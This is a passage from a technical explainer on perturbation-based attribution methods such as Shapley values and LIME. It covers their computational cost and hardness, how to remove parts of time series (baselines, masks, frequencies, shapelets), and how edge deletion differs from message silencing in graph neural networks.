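The credit data had ten features, which make 1,024 possible sets, and the program could use all of them. Allowing more sets would therefore not have helped. Most of the variation probably came from the 100 background rows, which the researchers redrew for each run.

Patel's reruns were much more stable. The median rank correlation between two runs was 0.997 for Kernel SHAP and 0.944 for LIME, and the top three features typically stayed the same. But Patel seems to have used the same 40 background rows in each run, which removes the source of variation that probably mattered most in the credit data.

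Users can check whether an explanation is stable by rerunning it. *Measuring Explainer Stability via Attribution Separability* (2026) found that its stability score for LIME and SHAP depended little on the number of runs, although five runs gave a slightly distorted result on one dataset. Even five runs require five times as many model calls as one.

Zhou and colleagues instead estimate how many copies LIME needs. (Their S-LIME is unrelated to the s-LIME of Gaudel and colleagues.) LIME often selects features one at a time, each time adding the one most correlated with what the linear model hasn't yet explained. S-LIME compares the two leading candidates and estimates the probability p that a rerun would reverse their order. If p is above the level α that the user accepts, it increases the number of copies from n to about

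n · (z(α) / z(p))²,

where z(p) is the value that a standard normal variable exceeds with probability p. Suppose 1,000 copies leave a 20% chance of a reversal and the user accepts 5%. The formula gives 1,000 × (1.645 / 0.842)², or about 3,800 copies. If two features are equally important, no number is enough, so the method needs an upper limit.

### When exact values are fast to compute

A program that can read a model's structure doesn't always have to go through all 2^d sets. Computer scientists call an algorithm fast, or polynomial-time, if its running time grows no faster than a fixed power of the problem's size. They call a problem hard if a fast algorithm for it would also give fast algorithms for a large class of problems that have no known fast algorithm.

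*On the Tractability of SHAP Explanations* (Van den Broeck, Lykov and colleagues, 2020) proved that, if the features are independent, computing Shapley values is as hard as computing the model's average output. One direction of the proof is simple, because the attributions add up to f(x) minus the average output, so subtracting their sum from f(x) gives the average.

The other direction uses the fact that the Shapley formula gives all sets of the same size the same weight. We therefore only need the total of F over all sets of each size, which we can call v₀, v₁ and so on up to v_d. For yes/no features, suppose feature i has the applicant's value with probability pᵢ. Raise each pᵢ to (pᵢ + z)/(1 + z) for some positive number z, and let E_z be the model's average output under the new probabilities. Then

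(1 + z)^d · E_z = v₀ + v₁z + v₂z² + … + v_d z^d.

Computing E_z for d + 1 values of z gives d + 1 linear equations, which determine all the totals. To get one feature's attribution, we do this twice for the other features, once with that feature set to "yes" and once with it set to "no". For a model with 30 features, this takes 60 averages instead of a billion values of F.

Averages are easy to compute for linear regressions, decision trees and sums of trees. They are hard to compute for neural networks with sigmoid (S-shaped) activation functions, and even for logistic regression, which uses a sigmoid to turn a linear score into a probability. A bank can avoid this difficulty by explaining the linear score instead, but the attributions then no longer add up to a probability.

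Real features are rarely independent, so the choice of replacement matters. *On the Computational Tractability of the (Many) Shapley Values* (Marzouk, Bassan and colleagues, 2025) compares the options. Its proofs, together with the results of Van den Broeck and colleagues, show the following when the replacements come from a dataset.

| Model | Baseline or marginal replacement | Conditional replacement |
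|---|---|---|
| Linear regression, decision tree, or trees whose outputs are added | fast | hard |
| Trees that vote for a class | hard | hard |
| Neural network with sigmoid activations | hard | hard |

Exact values are hard to compute with conditional replacement, even for a model that just returns one of its columns. For neural networks, they are hard to compute even with a baseline, the simplest replacement. *SHAP Meets Tensor Networks* (Marzouk and Bassan, 2025) shows that they are fast to compute for networks with binary weights and a fixed width, but that limiting depth instead of width doesn't help.

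Shapley values can also be hard to approximate. A bank might approve anyone who has a job and savings, or a guarantor and a long credit history, or any of many other such pairs. Arenas, Barceló and colleagues (2021) prove in *On the Complexity of SHAP-Score-Based Explanations* that no fast algorithm can reliably get within a chosen percentage of each Shapley value for rules like this, assuming some widely believed conjectures. For a slightly broader class of rules, even deciding which of two features has the larger Shapley value is hard.

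This is consistent with the square-root rule. Sampling can limit the error to, say, 0.01, but if the true value is 0.000001, that error is 10,000 times the true value. A loan applicant probably doesn't care about such a small attribution.

All these results concern the worst case as the number of features grows. A logistic regression with ten columns still has only 1,024 sets.

### Ways to cut the cost

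The simplest way to reduce the number of calls is to group features. Dividing the photograph into 196 square patches reduces occlusion from 50,177 calls to 197, though deciding how to draw the patches is a separate problem. Exact Shapley values need much larger groups. *Shapley in Context* (2026) explains risk scores that a language model gives to company filings, and treats each risk heading as one feature. An average filing has five headings, so there are only 2^5 = 32 sets of headings to evaluate. But the risk section is about 13.5 pages long, so each attribution covers nearly three pages and can't show which sentence mattered.

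For tree-based models, the TreeSHAP algorithm calculates the values from the structure of the trees. *The best way to select features?* (2020) notes that its results never vary between runs on the same forest, but do vary between forests trained on different parts of the data. But TreeSHAP works only for trees, while a sampling method works for any model the bank can run.

Better sampling keeps that flexibility. Kelodjou and colleagues sort the sets into layers. Layer 1 contains the sets that keep or replace exactly one feature, layer 2 those that keep or replace exactly two, and so on. With 15 features, the first three layers have 30, 210 and 910 sets. Given 1,200 calls, Kernel SHAP completes the first two layers and spreads the other 960 calls randomly over the rest. Their version also completes the third layer, which leaves 50 calls to spread randomly. With exactly 30 or 240 calls, no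 sets are chosen at random, so every run gives the same result.

Kelodjou and colleagues also propose using layer 1 alone. Each feature's score is then the average of its effect when added first and its effect when added last, plus a constant that is the same for every feature and makes the total right. This takes about 2d calls, or 2,000 for the sensor data. But it never tests the model with about half the features present, so it can give the same wrong answer every time if the model has important interactions there.

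Choosing the background rows more carefully also helps, but not enough. Hwang and colleagues tested "compress then explain", a method that selects a small set of rows to represent the whole dataset. With this method, the top feature differed in 32.0% of comparisons on the credit data, down from 42.9%.

Developers can also train a second network to predict the attributions. They show it many inputs and adjust it until its predictions fit the first model's outputs for perturbed copies of those inputs, for example by weighting the copies as Kernel SHAP does. Each new explanation then takes one run of the second network. If training uses 15 million calls and an ordinary explanation takes 60,000, the second network saves calls overall after 250 explanations. Ivanovs and colleagues list "real-time saliency", which uses a trained network to find the important parts of an image, among the faster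 perturbation methods.

This speed has drawbacks. Developers have to retrain the second network whenever the bank changes its model. Its predictions can be poor for applicants unlike those in its training data, and rerunning it won't reveal the error, because it gives the same answer each time. Sampling more sets for one applicant reduces the error of an ordinary explanation, but the second network's error can't be reduced this way.

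### What a language model costs

Large language models make the problem worse because each call is slow or costs money. *Investigating Linguistic Steering* (2026) used Kernel SHAP to measure how 100 adjectives in a prompt affect the answers of five models. It sampled 200 sets of adjectives per question for 285 questions on each model, a total of 285,000 calls. Two follow-up experiments raised the total to about 1,425,000. Made one at a time, at one second each, these calls would take about 16 days.

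For 100 features, 200 sets are only enough to fill layer 1. The paper calls this a practical compromise and relies on the number of questions to detect adjectives with large effects. That seems reasonable for a general finding about a model, but 284 other questions don't make the explanation of one answer more precise.

*llmSHAP* also considers a sliding window. This method calculates exact Shapley values for a few neighbouring features while keeping the rest of the prompt fixed, then moves the window and averages each feature's scores across windows. With windows of five words that move one word at a time, a prompt of 100 words needs at most 96 × 32 = 3,072 calls. The method never removes two distant words together, so if either of them is enough for the answer, both can get a score of zero.

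Other methods reduce the computation each call needs. *Localizing Input Uncertainty Quantification for Large Language Models via Shapley Values* (2026) keeps the question at the start of every prompt and changes only the clarifications that follow, so the software can store its internal results for the question and reuse them. This helps little if the explanation removes words near the start, because the model has to process everything after them again. The paper also reports good results with smaller models such as GPT-5.4-mini. However, a small model can't simply be substituted when the goal is to explain a large model's answer, because the attributions would describe the small model.

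## How can part of a time series be removed?

A time series is a list of measurements in order of time, such as the voltage of a heartbeat or a factory's hourly power use. A program can treat the readings from ten sensors over 100 time steps as one table row with 1,000 columns, so anyone who has enough compute for the model calls can run LIME or Kernel SHAP on them. But a time step lacks two things that a table column usually has.

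Unlike a column in a table, a position in a time series may have no fixed meaning. The third column of a loan table holds every applicant's income. But the third reading of a heartbeat recording can be the peak of one person's beat and the flat stretch before another's, depending on when each recording started.

Replacing one time step removes only the information that its neighbours don't also contain. If a thermometer takes a patient's temperature once a minute, the reading at 10:01 is almost the same as the readings at 10:00 and 10:02. A model can get the temperature from any of them, so replacing one reading hardly changes the output. Occlusion, which scores each reading by that change, can then give a low attribution to every minute of a fever, even if the model based its diagnosis on the fever.

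A model might also respond to a property that no single time step has, such as the order of the values, the shape of a heartbeat, the frequency of a vibration or the delay between a drug and its effect.

Balestra, Li and Müller (2023), in *On the Consistency and Robustness of Saliency Explanations for Time Series Classification*, tested whether explanations of a series agree when it is moved within the model's input. They placed each series early, in the middle or late in an input otherwise filled with random noise, and trained classifiers on all three versions. They then compared how an explanation ranked the steps of the series in each position. On power-demand data, the average rank correlation between positions for a permutation method was 0.936 with an LSTM, a network that reads the steps in order, but 0.040 with a Transformer, which can compare all steps at once. Integrated Gradients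 did no better on the Transformer, at 0.026, so the problem isn't specific to perturbation. Some of the disagreement may reflect a real difference in the classifier's behavior, since it can use the same values differently in another position.

### Removing a peak

To find out how much the 9 matters in the series 2, 4, 9, 4, 2, we can replace it with another value. Zero, a common baseline, gives 2, 4, 0, 4, 2, which has a trough where the peak was. The mean of the series, 4.2, leaves a barely visible bump. Linear interpolation between the neighbours gives 4 and a flat top.

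The attribution of the 9 depends on how we remove it and on what the model computes. One model might return the highest value in the series, while another might count the peaks, meaning values higher than both neighbours.

| Replacement | New series | Attribution if the model returns the highest value | Attribution if the model counts peaks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | 2, 4, 0, 4, 2 | 5 | −1 |
| Mean | 2, 4, 4.2, 4, 2 | 4.8 | 0 |
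| Interpolation | 2, 4, 4, 4, 2 | 5 | 1 |

The choice of replacement hardly matters for the first model, but for the second it determines whether the peak appears to lower the output, raise it or have no effect. Replacing the only peak with zero turns both 4s into peaks, so the count rises from 1 to 2.

Each replacement tests the model in a different situation. Using zero shows what the model would do if the signal dropped out for a moment, using the mean shows what it would do if this value were typical of the series, and interpolating shows what it would do if nothing had happened between the neighbours. The mean also includes the 9 it is supposed to remove, which raises it to 4.2, while the other four values average 3.

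Interpolation works for removing peaks but not changes of level. In the series 2, 2, 8, 8, interpolating the middle two values gives 2, 4, 6, 8. The rise is now gradual, but a model that compares the start with the end gives the same output as before.

The choice of replacement also matters on real data. In *Towards A Unified Information Bottleneck Framework for Time Series Explanations*, Zheng, Liu and colleagues (2026) took brain recordings from an epilepsy dataset and replaced the 10% of values that one explanation method, Dynamask, ranked highest. The classifier's score was 0.816 when they used the mean and 0.361 when they used zero. When they replaced randomly chosen values instead, the score was about 0.94 with either replacement. Dynamask would therefore seem to have found little of importance if tested with the mean, but a great deal if tested with zero. On a dataset of body movements,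 the two replacements gave almost the same result.

### Two models that agree on all real data

Neighbouring values can be so closely related that the data can't show which of them a model should use. Suppose a model makes a forecast from two readings, x₁ and then x₂, and the second has always equalled the first. Compare

f = x₂ and g = 2x₂ − x₁.

Both return 3 for the readings (3, 3), and they agree on every other real input too, so no amount of such data would give a reason to choose one over the other in training.

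A baseline of zero requires the outputs of f and g for (3, 0) and (0, 3), inputs that never occur. For these inputs, f returns 0 and 3, while g returns −3 and 6. Occlusion and the Shapley value therefore both attribute 0 to x₁ and 3 to x₂ for f, but −3 and 6 for g. A user who sees the attributions for g would conclude that the earlier reading lowered the forecast, although the two models have always made the same forecasts.

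The July 2026 preprint *The Failures of Marginal Influence-Based Attribution Methods for Global Time Series Explanations* argues from an example of this kind. It requires that models which agree on all real data get identical attributions, and that any reading which adds nothing once the other readings are known gets a score of zero. It then measures the importance of x₁ for three linear models. The first ignores x₁ and the second uses it, and for both, x₂ is a multiple of x₁ plus noise. The third resembles g, and x₂ is an exact multiple of x₁.

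Four of the methods it tests are Kernel SHAP, two adaptations of the Shapley value to sequences (TimeSHAP and ShapTime) and a version of LIME for forecasts (TS-MULE). The other three, explained below, replace values in more elaborate ways.

| Method | Model that ignores x₁ | Model that uses x₁ | Model like g |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score the preprint requires | 0 | above 0 | 0 |
| Kernel SHAP | 0.00 | 0.42 | 0.20 |
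| TimeSHAP | 0.00 | 0.22 | 0.11 |
| ShapTime | 1.27 | 1.60 | 1.80 |
| TS-MULE | 0.01 | 0.40 | 0.20 |
| FIT | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| WinIT | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Dynamask | 0.00 | 0.01 | 0.00 |

The first four methods all give x₁ a nonzero score in the model like g. But Kernel SHAP and TimeSHAP score the first two models correctly, which contradicts a figure caption in the preprint. According to the caption, scores of this type give x₁ the same value in both models and so can't distinguish them. The mathematical argument behind the caption concerns a score based on the model's average output when only x₁ is known. As with conditional replacement, this score can be nonzero for a reading that the model ignores. Kernel SHAP usually uses marginal replacement, which gives such a reading a score of exactly zero.

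This is weak evidence for a claim about time series methods in general. The models are linear and have only two time steps, which is too short for TS-MULE's main adaptation, dividing a series into segments. A score of 0.01 counts as an error for TS-MULE in the first column but as a success for Dynamask in the second. FIT and WinIT would have got the same results if they had returned zero for every input.

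The requirement of equal attributions is also debatable, for the same reason that researchers disagree about marginal and conditional replacement. An engineer might want to know what happens if the first sensor breaks and sends a zero. f would still return 3 but g would return 6, and equal attributions would hide that difference. Equal attributions make more sense for someone who only wants to know why a real forecast was 3.

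Even that person would have trouble with the preprint's other requirement. If x₂ always equals x₁, each reading adds nothing once the other is known, so both must get zero and nothing gets credit for the forecast. Shapley values with conditional replacement are the same for f and g. If the average reading is 0, each reading gets 1.5 points under both models, which meets the first requirement but breaks the second.

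### Removing a whole stretch

The most common adaptation is to remove several neighbouring steps together, so that the model can't recover a missing value from the one next to it. *Feature Importance Explanations for Temporal Black-Box Models* (Sood and Craven, 2021) does this for the permutation test. Its method, TIME, exchanges a window of one variable's values, such as blood pressure readings, between patients. If the model's error rises, the window contained something the model uses.

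TIME also looks for the shortest window that matters. It starts by exchanging the first half of the series. If this raises the error noticeably, TIME tries a shorter opening stretch, and otherwise a longer one, until it finds the longest one it can exchange without a noticeable rise in error. It then does the same from the other end. In their experiments, Sood and Craven let each discarded end account for at most 0.5% of the variable's total importance.

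TIME also tests whether order matters by shuffling the values in the window, so that 2, 4, 9, 4, 2 might become 9, 2, 4, 2, 4. A model that uses the average or the highest value still gives the same output, but a model that detects a rise followed by a fall probably doesn't. If each of 50 shuffles increases the error, the probability of this happening by chance is 1/51, or about 2%.

TIME assumes that all the series are aligned in time and that each variable has one important window. If a model uses the first and last hours of a day, TIME has to return the whole day. Exchanging windows between patients also creates jumps at the edges and can combine one patient's blood pressure with another's heart rate.

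The usual way to explain an individual prediction is to divide the series into segments and run LIME on those. Segments of equal length are simple but can cut a heartbeat in two. LIMESegment instead places boundaries between stretches that are similar throughout. It also builds its replacements from the signal's frequencies and measures closeness with dynamic time warping, a distance that lets one series stretch or shrink in time to match another. TS-MULE offers six ways to divide the series.

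The measured benefit is small. In *Time is Not Enough*, Chung, Jo and colleagues (2024) compared methods on nine datasets with three classifiers. LIMESegment's average faithfulness score was 0.148, and LIME's was 0.139. LIME's scores had a standard deviation of 0.05 across the classifiers. The two methods' average robustness scores were 0.60 and 0.58, respectively.

Even when a segment is well chosen, a cardiologist who learns that steps 40 to 55 mattered may still wonder whether the model responded to the signal's height or to how fast it rose. In *Interpreting Black-Box Time Series Classifiers using Parameterised Event Primitives*, Mekonnen, Longo and Dondio therefore use events (rises, falls, peaks and troughs) as the features of LIME's linear model. Their program replaces random segments, lists the events in each perturbed copy and groups similar events. The linear model then predicts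 the classifier's output from the number of events in each group.

But the replacements create new events. When zero replaces the 9 in 2, 4, 9, 4, 2, one peak becomes two peaks and a trough, and the linear model is fitted to all of them. Mekonnen and colleagues measured how faithful their explanations were to the classifier on 100 series from each of two datasets. On heartbeats, the average faithfulness was 0.76 with zeros and 0.67 with means. On recordings of hand movements, it was 0.64 with zeros and 0.44 with means. They suggest that zeros may be the better choice, but zeros may instead score higher because they cause larger and more regular changes in the output, which a linear model can fit more easily.

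### Realistic values and delayed effects

FIT, which Tonekaboni and colleagues published in 2020, trains a generator to fill the gap with realistic values predicted from the remaining measurements. It then uses the Kullback–Leibler divergence to compare the classifier's probabilities with and without the real measurement. The divergence is zero if the probabilities are the same and positive otherwise, so FIT shows that a measurement mattered but not whether it raised or lowered a class's probability.

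Suppose a nurse gives a drug at 8:00 and the patient's blood pressure falls at 10:00. A method that measures only the drug's effect on the 8:00 prediction may assign the drug no importance. WinIT extends FIT by adding up a measurement's effects on the predictions over a window of later steps. Someone has to choose the length of the window, and an effect that starts after the window ends is still not counted.

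With both methods, the explanation can be only as good as the generator. But if every series that begins with 2, 4 and ends with 4, 2 has a 9 in the middle, a perfect generator will put the 9 back, and the peak will get an attribution of zero. This can't explain why both methods missed the effect of x₁ in the preprint's second model. Because of the noise in that example, x₂ doesn't determine x₁, so good replacements should have revealed the effect.

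WinIT has also done poorly in larger tests. Zheng and colleagues used four artificial datasets in which they knew which values determined the class. They measured performance by AUPRC, the area under the precision-recall curve. Each point on this curve comes from choosing a threshold and counting every value with a higher attribution as important. Precision is the share of the counted values that really are important, and recall is the share of the really important values that were counted. AUPRC combines the two over all thresholds, and a perfect ranking scores 1. WinIT scored between 0.167 and 0.507. Integrated Gradients, which makes no special allowance for time, scored between 0.330 and 0.869 and did better on all four datasets.

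### Learning what to hide

Dynamask, which Crabbé and van der Schaar published in 2021, doesn't remove one feature after another. It gives every value in the series a number m between 0 and 1 and replaces the value x with

m·x + (1 − m)·μ,

where μ is a local average. A value with m = 1 stays as it is, and a value with m = 0 disappears into the average. The program adjusts all the numbers together, trying to hide as much as possible while keeping the model's output close to the original. Values that it can't hide without changing the output count as important.

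Dynamask handles groups of neighbouring steps without anyone having to draw boundaries. But it finds a set of values that is enough for the output, and there may be several such sets. If two sensors record the same fever, Dynamask can keep one and hide the other, and a user might conclude that the hidden one was useless. Chung and colleagues point out that Dynamask relies on the network's gradients, so unlike most perturbation methods, it can't work just by running the model.

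Dynamask offers three replacements: the average of a window around the step, the average of the steps up to and including it, and a blur that gives nearby steps more weight. All three are calculated partly from the original value. In our series, the average of the three middle values replaces the 9 with 5.7, so the peak becomes lower but doesn't disappear. A wider window removes more of it, but someone has to choose the width.

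Enguehard (2023), in *Learning Perturbations to Explain Time Series Predictions*, argues that local averages suit photographs better than series with long-term patterns. He imagines a signal with regular spikes and a larger one at the end. A regular spike is probably unimportant because it only continues the pattern, but smoothing it away breaks the pattern, which may change the model's output. Another regular spike would be a better replacement.

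He therefore lets a second neural network, NN, produce the replacements and trains it together with the mask. The program minimises

λ₁·Σ|m| + λ₂·Σ|NN(x)| + L,

where L measures how far the model's output has moved from the original. The first term rewards hiding values. The second keeps the replacements close to zero unless there is a reason for something else. Without it, the network could simply copy the series, and the program could then hide everything without changing the output.

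Enguehard tested this on 1,000 artificial series with three variables and 200 steps each. The series switch between two hidden states, and the label depends on the second variable in one state and on the third in the other. The first variable is irrelevant. These are some of the results, averaged over all thresholds.

| Method | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| LIME | 0.932 | 0.438 |
| Enguehard's method | 0.885 | 0.781 |
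| Dynamask | 0.711 | 0.763 |
| FIT | 0.421 | 0.549 |

LIME, which ignores time, had the highest precision of the ten methods in the test, and FIT had the lowest. Enguehard's method had the highest recall and also scored best on two measures of how informative and clear-cut the mask is. But average recall depends on the size of the scores as well as their order. A method that gave every important value 0.4 and every other value 0 would rank them perfectly but have an average recall of only 0.4. Methods that push their scores towards 0 and 1, as learned masks do, therefore have an advantage in average recall.

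The test is also weak for long-term patterns, because each label depends directly on a value at the same time step. The method still treats zero as "no information", which may be reasonable for data centred on zero but not for a patient's temperature in degrees. The second network also receives the whole series, including the values it is supposed to replace, so it can put some of their information back.

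TimeX++, a method by Zheng and colleagues, takes a similar approach but adds a penalty for unrealistic series. One network selects which values to keep, with another penalty for scattered choices. A second network combines the kept values with background noise drawn from the dataset to produce a complete series. Zheng and colleagues train both networks so that the classifier gives the new series the same label as the original. On the four artificial datasets, TimeX++ had AUPRCs between 0.759 and 0.947, the highest of all the attribution methods tested.

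The penalty only discourages out-of-distribution inputs during training, so the paper's claim that it "mathematically eliminates" the problem is too strong. Training the second network to preserve the label can also lead it to write evidence for that label into the background. Zheng and colleagues discourage this by penalising differences from a simple mixture of kept values and noise, so the result depends on how well the penalties balance each other.

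### Removing a frequency

The difference between a machine that hums at 10 cycles per second and one that hums at 20 is spread across the whole recording, so no single moment contains it. Removing one second barely changes the output of a classifier that relies on frequency. If the output does change, the explanation highlights the same second for both machines and doesn't show that the classifier used frequency. Chung and colleagues give sleep recordings as a real example, because frequency ranges distinguish the stages of sleep.

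Their framework, SpectralX, removes frequencies instead of time steps:

1. Divide the series into short overlapping windows and calculate how strong each frequency is in each window.
2. Treat each combination of a window and a frequency as a feature, and replace some of these features.
3. Convert the result back into an ordinary series.
4. Run the classifier on it and compare the outputs.

The classifier needs no changes, and the second step can use LIME, Kernel SHAP or another perturbation method. With frequencies, average faithfulness on the nine datasets rose from 0.139 to 0.146 for LIME and from 0.147 to 0.154 for the best of Chung and colleagues' own methods, but fell from 0.131 to 0.128 for Kernel SHAP. These differences are far smaller than the standard deviations across classifiers, which reached 0.08. Robustness improved more clearly, from 0.58 to 0.69 for LIME and from 0.59 to 0.70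 for Kernel SHAP.

The user has to choose the length of the windows. At 100 measurements per second, a window of 50 measurements covers half a second and can separate frequencies that are 2 cycles per second apart. A longer window separates frequencies more finely but locates them less precisely in time. The windows overlap by half, so most moments belong to two of them, and a frequency removed from one window partly survives in the other. A missing frequency is also a kind of baseline, and a brain recording without any activity in one band may be as unlike the classifier's training data as a heartbeat recording with a gap in it.

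### Shapes and their context

Doctors read a heartbeat by its parts, such as the QRS complex, the sharp spike when the heart's main chambers contract. In *SHAPEX*, Huang, Jin and colleagues (2025) try to find such parts automatically and use them as features. Their method learns a small set of shapelets, short patterns that help to tell the classes apart. It slides each shapelet along the series, marks the stretches that match it well and calculates a Shapley value for each stretch. It removes a stretch by replacing it with a straight line between its two ends.

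Huang and colleagues tested ShapeX on heartbeats, using the QRS complexes as the correct answer. *CoLaX* (Zhang, Frazzetto and colleagues, 2026) later added its method to the same comparison.

| Method | AUPRC | Average precision | Average recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| WinIT | 0.305 | 0.443 | 0.347 |
| Dynamask | 0.328 | 0.525 | 0.108 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.418 | 0.595 | 0.320 |
| TimeX++ | 0.660 | 0.726 | 0.460 |
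| ShapeX | 0.723 | 0.840 | 0.696 |
| CoLaX | 0.741 | 0.765 | 0.674 |

Dynamask's average recall is 0.108 here, although it was 0.763 on Enguehard's artificial series, so a good result on one kind of data is weak evidence of a good result on another. The papers also report the same scores for the older methods, but these scores were probably reused, so their agreement isn't independent confirmation. The labels show where a cardiologist would look, so a faithful explanation gets a low score if the classifier uses something else.

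ShapeX's AUPRC depended far more on its learned shapes, called shapelets, than on the values that replaced removed segments. Using zeros instead of straight lines lowered it only from 0.723 to 0.709, but it fell to 0.367 when Huang and colleagues stopped rewarding shapelets for being different from one another. In a separate test on 112 datasets, they removed the time steps that each method ranked lowest, and on average the classifier's performance held up best with ShapeX's rankings.

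The approach assumes that the classifier uses the shapes that ShapeX finds, but ShapeX learns them from the labels in the data, not from the classifier. If the classifier relies on an artefact at the end of the recording that matches none of the shapes, the explanation has no feature to attribute the prediction to. Huang and colleagues list other limits: the user has to tune the number and length of the shapelets, the method needs its own training phase, and they developed it for series with a single variable.

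The same shape can also mean different things in different contexts. A burst of fast heartbeats is normal in someone who is running but may be a warning sign in someone who is asleep. Zhang and colleagues therefore add a second network to CoLaX that summarises the whole series. The summary changes how strongly each learned shape responds and so determines which stretches become features. This improves the choice of stretches to test, but the Shapley values still come only from the classifier's outputs. Those outputs would differ between the runner and the sleeper even without the summary, because the rest of the series stays in place when a stretch is removed.

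That choice made a large difference on artificial data where the same pattern mattered in some series but not others. CoLaX averaged an AUPRC of 0.888 over four datasets, against 0.637 for a version that gave each shape the same weight in every series. On the real heartbeats, its AUPRC was only slightly higher than ShapeX's, and ShapeX had better precision and recall. In a first test with two variables, versions of CoLaX and ShapeX scored 0.535 and 0.488, respectively.

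CoLaX keeps ShapeX's straight-line replacement, so it has the same problem with changes of level. The two papers disagree about what the scores mean. Huang and colleagues call their scores causal, because replacing a stretch is an intervention on the model's input. Zhang and colleagues intervene in the same way but call their scores correlational. It is fair to call the scores causal if that means that replacing this heartbeat with a straight line changed this classifier's output. It doesn't follow that the heartbeat is a sign of disease, or that the classifier would react in the same way to a patient whose heartbeat was really different.

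## How can part of a graph be removed?

A graph consists of nodes and the edges that connect them. The nodes might be atoms joined by chemical bonds, people joined by friendships, or traffic sensors joined by roads. A node can have any number of edges, whereas every reading in a time series except the first and the last has two neighbours. Most nodes also have attributes, such as an atom's element or the speed of the cars passing a sensor.

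A graph's connections are part of the input, so an explanation has to account for them too. Two molecules with the same atoms can behave differently because their bonds differ.

### How messages travel through a graph

A graph neural network (GNN) processes a graph in layers. Ying, Bourgeois and colleagues (2019), in *GNNExplainer*, describe each layer as three steps:

1. Each node sends a message to each of its neighbours. The message depends on the current states of the two nodes and sometimes on the type of edge.
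2. Each node combines the messages it receives, for example by adding or averaging them.
3. Each node calculates its new state from the combined message and its old state.

A node's state starts as its attributes. After one layer, it also reflects the node's neighbours, and after two layers, their neighbours. A GNN with three layers can therefore only use information from up to three edges away when it classifies a node. To classify a whole graph, such as a molecule, the GNN combines the final states of all the nodes.

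### What could be removed?

Node attributes are the part of a graph most like table columns. An explanation method can replace them with a baseline or with values from other nodes. Ying and colleagues avoid zero because an important attribute can already be close to zero, so replacing it with zero would change almost nothing. They instead draw the replacement from the attribute's marginal distribution in the data. This can create impossible combinations, for example by turning a carbon atom with four bonds into an oxygen atom with four bonds.

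Removing a node also removes its edges, so the attribution mixes the effect of the node's attributes with the effect of its connections. In a social network, a person who links two groups of friends may matter to a prediction only because of that link. Replacing the person's attributes would leave the link in place and miss its effect.

An edge has no neutral value. A bank can replace an applicant's income with the average income, which many people have. But an edge is usually either there or not, and its absence is also information. If a GNN counts a person's friends, deleting a friendship represents two people as not being friends rather than hiding whether they are.

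Deleting edges can also produce graphs that could not exist. In a nitro group, a nitrogen atom is bonded to two oxygen atoms. Deleting one of those bonds leaves an oxygen atom that belongs to the molecule but isn't attached to it. Deleting one edge from a ring of six carbon atoms turns the ring into a chain, and deleting two breaks it into separate pieces.

The number of possible deletions is also a problem, because a graph with m edges has 2^m sets of edges. Testing one edge at a time takes much less computation, but Ying and colleagues point out that an edge sometimes matters only because it forms a cycle with another path. Attributions for single edges represent such joint effects badly, as attributions for single columns do in tabular data.

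A larger subgraph, such as a whole nitro group, is often closer to what a chemist would recognise as a reason. But finding the right subgraph is hard, because the number of candidates grows exponentially with the size of the graph.

### Deleting an edge or silencing its message

After choosing which edges to remove, we still have to decide what removing them means. Suppose a node averages the messages 3, 6 and 9, which gives 6, and we want to remove the edges that carried the 3 and the 6. If we delete them from the graph, the node has one neighbour left and its average rises to 9. If we set the two messages to zero but leave the edges in place, the node still divides by three and its average falls to 3.

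Removing one edge at a time gives the following attributions.

| Message on the removed edge | Attribution if the edge is deleted | Attribution if the message is silenced |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | −1.5 | 1 |
| 6 | 0 | 2 |
| 9 | 1.5 | 3 |

The message of 6 seems irrelevant if we delete its edge, but not if we silence it. This is the old problem of choosing a replacement. Silencing replaces a message with zero. Deleting an edge from an average has the same effect as replacing its message with the mean of the remaining messages, so a message equal to that mean seems irrelevant.

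In *What Does It Mean to Remove an Edge?*, Di Mauro, Grassia and Mangioni (2026) study this ambiguity in trained GNNs. They prove that deletion and silencing give the same output if the final step uses only the nodes' final states and every layer meets two conditions. First, adding a message of zero must not change the combined message. A sum meets this condition, but an average doesn't, because the extra zero increases the number it divides by. Second, the weight of each remaining message must not depend on which other edges exist.

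The graph isomorphism network (GIN) meets both conditions because it simply adds up the messages. In our example, the sum is 18 with all three messages and 9 after either kind of removal.

The graph convolutional network (GCN) also adds up messages, but it first multiplies each one by

1 / √(d_u · d_v),

where d_u and d_v are the numbers of edges at the sender and the receiver, plus one each. If both have three edges, the weight is 1/√16, or 0.25. After we delete two of the receiver's other edges, the weight of the remaining message rises to 1/√8, or about 0.35. Silencing the two messages leaves it at 0.25.

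GATv2, a graph attention network, learns how much weight to give each of a node's neighbours. These attention weights add up to 1 at each node, so deleting one neighbour raises the weights of the others.

Di Mauro and colleagues measured the largest difference between the two operations on a small graph, using untrained networks and every possible set of removed edges.

| Network | Largest difference in output |
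|---|---|
| GIN | 0.000 |
| GraphSAGE with a sum | 0.000 |
| GraphSAGE with an average | 0.410 |
| GCN | 0.605 |
| GATv2 | 0.715 |

The two versions of GraphSAGE, another kind of GNN, had the same weights, so their results differ only because one adds the messages and the other averages them. The operations always agree on networks that meet the conditions, but they can also agree on networks that don't. For example, a node could multiply every message by its number of neighbours before averaging, which gives an ordinary sum.

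Which operation to use depends on the question. Deletion shows what the GNN would predict if two people weren't friends, while silencing shows what it would predict if they were still friends but no information passed between them.

### Does the choice change which explanation looks better?

Researchers often score an explanation by its deletion fidelity, which is how much the model's output changes when they remove the features the explanation ranks highest. For GNNs, the person testing an explanation may remove edges differently from how the explanation method removed them to build its ranking.

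To test whether this matters, Di Mauro and colleagues trained GNNs to classify whole graphs from nine datasets, four artificial and five real. The real ones consist of molecules and Reddit discussions. For each combination of dataset and architecture, they trained networks with two to five layers, using ten random seeds for each depth. They explained each network's predictions for up to 50 test graphs.

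The researchers ranked the edges with two versions of Integrated Gradients. Along the path between the baseline and the input, one version faded out the edges themselves, and the other faded out only the messages. They tested each ranking with both removal operations, removing the top 10% to 50% of edges and measuring the area under the curve of output changes.

If F(build, test) is this area, the statistic of interest is

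D = [F(delete, delete) − F(silence, delete)] + [F(silence, silence) − F(delete, silence)].

The first bracket is the deletion ranking's advantage in the deletion test, and the second is the silencing ranking's advantage in the silencing test. D is zero if the gap between the two rankings is the same in both tests. For GCNs trained on Mutagenicity, a set of molecules, the deletion ranking was ahead by 0.892 in the deletion test but behind by 0.222 in the silencing test, so D was 1.114.

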